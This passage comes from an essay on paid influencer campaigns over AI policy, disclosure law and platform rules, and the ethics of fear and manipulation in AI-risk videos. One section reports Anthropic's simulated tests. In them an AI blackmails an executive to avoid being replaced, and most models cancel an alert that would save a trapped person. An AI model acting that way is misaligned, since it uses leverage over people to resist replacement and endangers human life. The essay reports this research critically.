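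Linke's and Madson's followers could see that somebody had paid, but not that the money came from a group trying to influence AI policy, so the Tech Oversight Project's label for these ads, "undisclosed influencer ads", is only partly accurate. Followers might also have found it useful to know that the campaign had sought out creators with left-leaning audiences and that a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about it.

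### Following the links

The evidence for a second set of campaigns is more indirect. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, the Midas Project reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles about AI. It believes that the marketing firm Urban Legend organised the campaigns. The investigation relied on what happened when someone clicked a link:

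1. An influencer posted a shortened link to an article.
2. The link briefly sent the reader through a tracking site, mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The reader arrived at the article, in many cases through an address that named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

The Midas Project found over 8,000 such posts, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. The most common claims were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that Nvidia should be able to sell chips to China. Three of the promoted articles were cautious or pro-safety. A single client probably didn't pay for all of this, since some campaigns attacked OpenAI while one post named Build American AI, which the Midas Project connects to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

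TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* said that more than 80 influencers had promoted chip exports, but that number covers all the AI campaigns.

The claims about both campaigns vary in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| SM4 offered creators money on behalf of Build American AI | Lorenz's own invitation, and confirmation from other creators | Documented |
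| More than 80 influencers used Urban Legend's tracking links | The redirects and the "urban_legend" tags | Strong |
| Urban Legend paid them for those posts | Its 2023 contract terms, which promise fees for results such as clicks, and one influencer's post inviting others to sign up | Likely, but inferred |
| Build American AI paid for one of the posts | The post's own advertising label | Strong, for that post |
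| Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, paid for others | They promoted articles by the group's policy adviser | Suggestive |
| Nvidia paid | Several campaigns served its interests | No conclusive link |

Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites whose articles it apparently promoted didn't respond. Radauskas (2026) reported in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that there was no conclusive link to Nvidia and that OpenAI has distanced itself from the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project's headline, which lists OpenAI first among the funders, may therefore overstate the company's role.

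The Midas Project is an AI safety watchdog that chose to investigate the other side, but it has published its data, so sceptics can follow the links. Its weaker work deserves more caution. In January 2026, Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* pointed to a burst of similar posts against a bill on chip exports, starting the day after President Trump approved a sale to China. The shared wording and timing are good evidence that the posts had a common source, but commentators also copy talking points without being paid.

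Campaigns have also paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI, according to Bensinger and Thompson (2026). Their article, *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, mainly describes a similar campaign in which a progressive group paid more than 100 people up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of those people complained about Texas grocery bills and later admitted that he didn't live in Texas.

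### Choosing the script or choosing the creator

Build American AI suggested what creators should say, while the safety programmes mostly influence videos through the people and topics they choose. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute prioritised content about the industry's "race-to-replace", emerging risks and incidents, and losing control of advanced AI. A creator who thought these dangers were exaggerated could apply, but would have little chance of a grant.

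Frame's 60% rule is looser, because it covers AI's effects on society in general. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mainly in relation to work. But Frame also considered applicants' past engagement with AI safety when choosing its second group, and a funder has little need to edit creators' scripts if it picks people who already agree with it.

Hank Green is the clearest exception, since he took ControlAI's money while doubting its central claim. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither he nor ControlAI's founder told the newspaper who had approved the *SciShow* script.

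Creators often say that they promote only what they believe, and Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, agree that payment and sincere belief often go together. The payments can still mislead viewers about how common a view is. If one funder pays ten creators who already worry about superintelligence to bring it up in the same month, a viewer may conclude that everyone has started worrying about it.

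### What a label can leave out

A label can say that someone paid, who paid, or what the payer wants. Linke's and Madson's labels said only that someone had paid. Most of the Urban Legend posts had no label, and the one that named Build American AI disclosed who paid but not what it wanted.

The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is better than asking them to hide it, but it lets them choose the wording and position. A sentence at the start of a video or a line at the bottom of its description could comply, though far fewer people would see the line in the description.

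Someone could easily check whether creators who work with safety groups tell viewers about the groups' involvement. They could watch the 14 videos that ControlAI worked on with creators in the period its founder reported on, and note whether the creator of each one names ControlAI aloud, on screen, only in the description or nowhere.

Fellowships are harder to label because no sponsor pays for a particular video. A Frame fellow might make 30 videos while the programme pays for her housing. A notice on every video would seem excessive, but without one her viewers can't know that she has agreed to make most of her content about AI. Disclosing the fellowship in her profile while it lasts would be a sensible compromise.

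### American rules stop short of causes

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides say that people who promote a product must clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect, such as a payment. Their definition of a product includes companies and whole industries. The guides explain how the commission applies a law against deceptive business practices, and that law mostly doesn't cover nonprofits.

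Linzer and colleagues say the guidance doesn't apply to political partnerships, so a paid video asking viewers to support a law against superintelligence seems to fall outside it. Linke's post is harder to classify. She recommended using AI and building it in America, without mentioning a candidate or a bill. A regulator could argue that she was advertising an industry, but the client was a nonprofit with political aims, and its lawyers would presumably reply that she was taking part in a policy debate.

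The Federal Election Commission's rules on advertising disclaimers usually don't cover influencers' posts. A New York Times investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (August 2026) found that no federal rule requires people to disclose payment for political support on social media, and that only a few states have such rules. Viewers would usually have to search a candidate's spending reports to learn whether an influencer was paid. California's regulator investigated posts by influencers who hadn't disclosed that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, but it closed the case without fines.

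### TikTok, YouTube and the European Union

TikTok bans political advertising in the US, including posts that creators are paid to make. Whether the ban covers videos about AI risk depends on what counts as political. When the Mozilla Foundation examined the policy in 2021, the ban covered positions on issues of public importance, but nonprofits could advertise causes if their motives weren't partisan. Under that version, TikTok might have allowed a nonprofit's clip explaining how engineers train AI systems but not one demanding a new law. The same rules would have applied to Build American AI's warnings about China.

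The ban also gives creators a reason to hide payments, because labeling a political video as paid shows TikTok that they broke its rules. Creators who don't disclose the payment will probably keep both the money and their accounts.

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion. Its definition of sponsorship covers videos that promote a funder's message as well as its product, so ControlAI's collaborations should qualify. When creators declare a promotion, YouTube shows the notice "Includes paid promotion" for the first ten seconds of the video. The notice doesn't name the sponsor, so viewers learn who paid only if the creator tells them.

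The European Union's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, goes further. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Each one must carry a label that identifies it as a political advertisement, names the sponsor and links to details including the amount paid. The regulation would probably cover a sponsored video urging people in Ireland to write to their representatives about an AI law.

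These obligations led Google to stop selling political advertising in the EU and to prohibit paid political promotions on YouTube there. YouTube might therefore refuse a campaigner's video even if the campaigner is willing to meet every disclosure requirement.

### A fake consultancy and 60 influencers

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether influencers would hide political payments. It invented a consultancy and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. It matched the offer to each person's politics and asked them not to tell viewers about the money.

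Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 influencers were interested in the offers and didn't object to hiding the payments. Five refused and two questioned the condition. One of the two, Heather Overstreet, a conservative with 73,200 followers, told the callers they weren't allowed to do this and cited Missouri's disclosure rules. She later posted a recording of the call.

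NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates its result with the headline claim that 35% of influencers "agree" to these terms. The 35% are the 21 of 60 influencers who expressed interest. NewsGuard then interviewed 12 of the 21 or their representatives by phone, and nine, or 15% of the original 60, confirmed that they would conceal the payment. Three of the nine answers came from talent managers, one of whom later denied having accepted anything. If the other interested influencers had confirmed at the same rate, the total would have been about 16, or 26%.

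Even 15% is high for an arrangement that TikTok prohibits. But NewsGuard chose candidates the influencers were likely to favour, so it tested whether they would hide a payment, not whether they would change their opinions for money. It also didn't test offers from AI groups. The creators whom ControlAI or Build American AI approach may be more careful, especially if most of their income comes from brands that expect paid posts to be properly labelled.

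Clearer law might not be enough to make creators disclose payments. Songs are commercial products, so the endorsement guides plainly apply to people who take money to promote them. Yet five music influencers told NPR that they often don't disclose these payments (*Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs*, 2026). One of them, Carly Bogie, charges $150 to $400 to promote a song. She labels her advertisements for headphone brands but not her song promotions.

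### Do viewers notice, and does it matter to them?

Most experiments on disclosure concern brands, and they suggest people overlook many labels. In a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, 242 people read a news page that contained a sponsored article, and fewer than 8% recognised it as advertising. When the researchers tracked readers' eyes in a second experiment, many more people looked at a label in the middle of the article than at one above it.

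In 2012, Sophie Boerman and her colleagues tested sponsorship notices in a television programme with 116 viewers. A six-second notice made the brand easier to remember, but it also helped people recognise the sponsored content as advertising, which made them more critical of the content and less favourable to the brand. YouTube's notice lasts longer, but it appears before viewers know what the video will argue and doesn't name the sponsor.

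A 2020 meta-analysis led by Martin Eisend found that disclosure generally helps people recognise advertising and makes them somewhat less favourable to the brand and the source. It is less clear how well this applies to messages about causes. In Fukada's experiment, warnings only partly weakened the effect of frightening messages, and Gallegos and colleagues found that policy messages were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-written. Naming the funder could matter more than a warning or an AI label, because it reveals a motive.

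Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey by the Rainey Center in which 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even if the creators disclose it, and 18% said they should. Three quarters were concerned about creators taking money from campaigns, political committees or platforms while posting about politics. These answers don't show whether viewers would discount a paid post by a presenter they have watched for years.

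A study could easily underestimate the effect of disclosure if few viewers notice the label. Suppose a sponsored AI risk video raises support for licensing by 3 percentage points, and learning who paid halves the effect on a viewer. If 8% of viewers notice the label, the average effect falls only to 2.88 points, and a researcher would probably conclude that disclosure makes no difference. If 90% notice, it falls to 1.65 points. Researchers who test labels on AI videos should therefore ask viewers afterwards who paid for the video, to check whether they noticed the label.

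## The line between education and manipulation

A video can mislead viewers or frighten them unfairly even if a label correctly shows who paid for it. Critics of AI risk videos often call them manipulative, while their makers usually say they are educating the public. Scholars define manipulation in several ways, so the same video can count as manipulative under one definition but not under another.

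### Three accounts of manipulation

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), counts an attempt to influence a choice as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, because nobody can deliberate about a message they didn't notice. A milder case is a health official's warning that skipping a precaution will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but the plain numbers would worry people much less. Sunstein's later definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective choice.

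*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives dressing well for a job interview as a counterexample. One good suit is almost no evidence of what someone is like at work, so the applicant is hoping for an effect that has little to do with reasoning, yet few people would call this manipulation. Sunstein could reply that the interviewer still deliberates sufficiently, but then two people who disagree about whether a video is manipulative will disagree about how much deliberation is sufficient.

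In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision they face. Desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Persuaders manipulate someone when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

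People can manipulate others without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about layoffs at her company, and her partner Jack reminds her of them so that he can bully her into spending the holidays with his family. Her worry is reasonable but has nothing to do with the holidays. Noggle also counts deliberate omissions as manipulation, such as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go to salaries and other overheads.

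A teenager who nags for a new phone is a counterexample to Noggle's account. The parents understand the situation perfectly and give in because they want some peace. Most people would still call the nagging manipulative.

Noggle's account also raises the question of what determines the ideal settings. If it is the persuader's own view, a campaigner who sincerely expects extinction can show a terrifying film without manipulating anyone, but a cynic who shows the same film manipulates the audience. If it is the facts, nobody can fully judge the film without knowing how dangerous AI is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about which it is.

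In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Learning when a user is most anxious and showing her frightening videos at those times would fit this definition. Guilt trips don't fit it, because the target usually knows what the other person wants and how they are trying to get it.

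*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but argues that it fails where it matters most. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works, whether or not it gives people good reasons. This describes some online video well. Creators often test several titles and keep the one that attracts the most clicks, so they can end up with a misleading title without intending to mislead anyone.

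### Methods that favour the truth

In his 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander, who ran the experiment that assigned AI essays by birth date, suggested another way to judge persuasion. He calls a method asymmetric if it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. His main example is careful argument, since true claims should survive scrutiny more often than false ones. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for either side, and Alexander puts rhetoric and storytelling in the same category.

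According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz told an audience of creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". An AI company could evoke the same emotion with a film about a child who dies because regulators delayed an AI-designed drug. If both kinds of story persuade viewers, that isn't evidence of which one is right.

Persuading people with factual claims doesn't always favour the truth either. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, perhaps because listeners had little chance to check them. Creators can give the truth an advantage by making their own mistakes easier to catch, for example by linking to the paper they describe or inviting a well-prepared critic to reply.

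A reasonable rule is to use symmetric methods to get people's attention and asymmetric ones to convince them. Banning symmetric methods altogether would be too strict. Good lighting helps honest presenters and liars equally, but a careful video does no good if nobody watches it. The rule is hardest to follow in titles, because a title has to attract attention and usually also contains a claim.

### "Murder" and the 17-second trick

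Spartz tried the word "blackmail" in his video's title, and then "murder". Both words have a basis in simulations described in Anthropic's 2025 paper. In one, an AI system at an invented company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room where he would soon die, and the AI system could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models Anthropic tested were willing to cancel it. Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

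"Murder" is a fair word for deliberately cancelling someone's rescue, but without a word such as "simulated", many people will assume that the victim was real. The video can explain that nobody died, but most people who see a title never click on it. If 5% of them click, a video with 10 million views has had its title shown about 200 million times, about 190 million of them without the explanation. Adding "in a test" would solve most of this problem, though the video would probably get fewer views.

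ControlAI's collaboration *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* exaggerates the remedy as well as the danger. The trick is to send a message to a lawmaker. One message could contribute to a law that prevents a disaster, so the title isn't strictly false, but the chance of that happening is tiny.

The best defence of the title is that it is a joke. Most YouTube viewers have seen hundreds of titles that promise a simple trick, and they find out what this trick is by watching. Sunstein accepts that some manipulation is a form of play, "undertaken with a smile and a wink". The title would do more harm if viewers took it literally, sent one message and concluded they had done their part.

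### What viewers learn about AI 2027

The dispute over AI in Context's first documentary concerns what the film left out. A critic on an online forum argued that viewers needed to know three things about *AI 2027*, the forecast it dramatises:

- The forecast depends heavily on its authors' own guesses, so someone who doesn't share or trust those guesses has no particular reason to accept its conclusions.
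- According to other critics, the authors' choices about how to build their model largely determine the dates, whatever data they put in.
- The authors rely on extending a graph by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis consider the graph a poor basis for such predictions.

The critic also thought the film implied that most experts agreed with the forecast. In a 2025 survey by a society of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AI with general, human-level abilities. This is a good reason not to imply a consensus, but a person could doubt existing approaches and still find the forecast plausible, because the AI systems in *AI 2027* speed up research and discover new methods.

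The film's makers partly reply in their account of the project. They acknowledge that some viewers found the film too speculative or alarmist. They also say that technical advisers give feedback on scripts, and that the host, Aric Floyd, understands the subject deeply and has formed his own views. This is reassuring about accuracy, but an adviser could confirm that a script describes the forecast correctly without asking whether viewers will understand where its dates came from.

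The makers could add that every forecast about a new technology depends on judgement, including the sceptics' forecasts, and that a film can't interrupt its story to explain a statistical model. But it could include one sentence, such as "These dates are the authors' best guess, and many researchers expect it to take decades longer." That sentence matters more because the team believes Floyd succeeds partly by seeming neutral, and viewers are less likely to look for contestable judgements when the presenter doesn't seem to be taking a side. Whether the forecast proves right doesn't affect whether the film was candid about its uncertainty in 2025.

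### Is it fair to frighten people?

Fear can be the correct response to a danger. In Noggle's example, fear makes people pay attention to an approaching tornado. If AI could kill everyone, a viewer who feels no fear is responding wrongly to the danger, and a film that frightens her improves her understanding. Sunstein similarly argues that graphic warnings on cigarettes may correct smokers' tendency to underestimate the risk in a way that statistics don't. Fear can be reasonable even when the danger is unlikely, as it is for a patient with a 5% chance of dying in surgery.

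The case against using fear to persuade people about AI risk is that experts dispute the size of the danger, whereas the evidence that smoking kills was overwhelming long before governments put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Fear also narrows people's attention, as Noggle notes in discussing how emotions work, so a frightened viewer may be worse at judging whether she should be frightened. A film could frighten viewers first and rely on that fear to make its argument seem stronger.

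The order and the amount of fear therefore both matter. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told creators that he sometimes introduces himself to strangers in bars and says, "I think we might all die." This is alarming, but it is his honest opinion, and the stranger can ask why he thinks so. Ten minutes of ominous music and burning cities would be equally frightening whether the chance of extinction were 0.01% or 10%. Video makers who want viewers' fear to match the risk have to tell them how likely they think extinction is and how much experts disagree.

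### May a campaigner lead with jobs?

Message tests suggest that people find messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, so a campaigner who mainly fears extinction has a reason to talk about jobs. Teachers and doctors also start from what their audience cares about. Ladish found that technical terms such as "mesa-optimizers" meant nothing to people outside the field. Janet Oganah, the Frame fellow who talks about AI and work, says that her viewers may be feeling AI's effects completely differently from people in San Francisco.

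People can also support the same law for different reasons. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. No one would expect each of them to give the others' reasons before asking for support.

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions for ideal democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept and emotions that the persuader doesn't share. A campaigner who warns that AI will cause unemployment would meet this standard if she really worries about it, even if she worries more about extinction, but not if she privately expects AI to create plenty of jobs.

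Even a campaigner who passes Dowding's test may be hiding something. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators project intentions that differ from their real ones. Suppose a nurse writes to her representative because a video told her that AI threatens hospital jobs. She could reasonably feel used if she later learned that the group behind the video cares mainly about extinction, and that the law she supported would limit the training of very powerful systems but do little for nurses.

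The law that campaigners ask for therefore matters more than the subject they open with. If the law would protect jobs, a sincere argument about jobs is enough. If its main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, campaigners should tell viewers that before asking them to act. The script Engagious tested met this standard because it moved from jobs to catastrophe before describing the policies. An advertisement that mentioned only jobs and then asked for a ban on superintelligence would not meet it.

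### Does urgency excuse leaving out objections?

Most moral philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Sunstein also allows that a well-meaning manipulator may have an excuse when there is no time to persuade people properly. A campaigner who expects superintelligence within a few years might argue that the whole world is that short of time. In AI Impacts' polls, unanswered counter-arguments seemed to lower people's estimates of the risk, so including them might lose support that humanity needs. AI companies also have the money to make the opposing case themselves.

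A minute-long video has to leave out almost everything, and viewers don't expect an advertisement to be balanced. Sunstein is more tolerant of manipulation in advertising and election campaigns than in government communication because he thinks people's expectations matter.

In the ticking-bomb scenario, the interrogator knows that there is a bomb. Whether AI is an emergency is one of the questions viewers are supposed to decide for themselves, and a campaigner who hides the best objections decides it for them. Anyone convinced of an emergency could use the same argument to justify hiding objections, including people who believe that slowing AI down would let China dominate the world.

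Good intentions alone don't make manipulation acceptable. Sunstein sorts manipulators into those who are "benign and informed" and those who are "malign or uninformed", and he considers even mild manipulation by the second group unacceptable. A sincere campaigner who is wrong about the danger belongs to the second group, and she can't know that she is wrong if she never takes the objections seriously.

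The time pressure is also less severe than the comparison suggests. AI in Context spent about nine weeks on its first documentary and eleven on its second, which is enough time to find the strongest objection and answer it. Urgency is a poor reason to leave out disagreement, even if it may justify keeping a video short. The creator of a short clip could at least say that many experts disagree and link to one of them.

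### Distress and hopelessness

A video can harm viewers even if every word is true. People felt less able to help prevent nuclear war after watching *The Day After*, and an AI risk video could have a similar effect. Studies of AI messages usually treat more concern as a success, so they can easily miss when concern turns into sleeplessness or despair.

Rare harms add up when the audience is large. If AI in Context's first documentary reached 6.2 million people and seriously distressed one in a thousand, it harmed about 6,200 people. That rate is invented, but the result is not far below the middle estimate of 8,700 lasting supporters. A video maker who counts supporters should also try to count distressed viewers.

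A video maker who thinks that an AI catastrophe is very likely would be lying if she ended by telling viewers that everything would probably be fine. Doctors face a similar problem when they give a bad diagnosis, but they can watch the patient's reaction, answer questions and arrange another appointment. A YouTube presenter can't do these things for most viewers, but she can explain how uncertain the forecasts are, suggest something useful to do and avoid aiming the most frightening material at children.

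### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", a hostile name for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

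That is evidence of an interest in the book, but it doesn't establish why the attack happened. The newspaper described the person only as the alleged attacker. Even if a court convicts them and confirms that they wrote the posts, it would take more evidence to show that the book motivated the attack or that they wouldn't have turned violent without it. Lehane made his accusation about the cause as a senior employee of the company whose chief executive was the target, and the company has an interest in discrediting its critics.

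There is still a serious argument that campaigners bear some responsibility for violence by people who see their videos. If people hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some may conclude that violence against those companies is self-defence. If a video reaches 10 million people and one in a million is inclined to violence, it reaches ten such people. The video's maker can't identify them but can foresee that they exist.

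On the other side, if speakers were responsible for whatever their most violent listener did, nobody could warn about any deadly danger, and climate scientists and critics of wars would have to stay silent too. An attacker makes a choice that almost nobody else who heard the same warning made, and the possibility of violence doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

I find the second argument a stronger defence of warning people at all, but it doesn't excuse every way of doing it. Campaigners can criticise a company's decisions without portraying its staff as murderers, and they can say that violence is wrong. They should be especially careful with proposals that involve force. Yudkowsky's suggestion that governments be willing to bomb a rogue data centre was about enforcing an international agreement, and a ten-second clip could easily leave that out. Giving frightened people a lawful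 way to act, such as writing to a representative, may also help, though nobody has tested whether it prevents violence.

### Tests a maker could apply

No definition of manipulation settles every case, but a maker can learn a lot from a few questions before publishing:

1. **Would viewers object if they saw how we made this?** Sunstein says that manipulation often leaves people with a justified sense of betrayal. Viewers probably wouldn't mind learning that a team had tried six thumbnails. They might mind learning that it had removed "simulated" from the title because the word reduced clicks.
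2. **Would this technique work equally well for the opposite conclusion?** If so, it can help to hold viewers' attention, but the video also needs evidence that they can check.
3. **Would the researchers accept our description of their work?** Spartz could have sent his new title to one of the paper's authors and asked whether it was fair.
4. **Do we believe the reasons we are giving?** A campaigner who wouldn't use an argument with a well-informed friend shouldn't use it with strangers.
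5. **What do viewers believe afterwards?** This is the most useful question, because makers don't have to rely on their own judgement to answer it.

To answer the last question, a team could show a rough cut to 300 people and ask them whether anyone died in the experiment, what the forecast's dates are based on and why some experts disagree. If 60 of them thought that a real person had died, the team would have misled a fifth of the test audience, even if unintentionally, and could fix the script before releasing the video.
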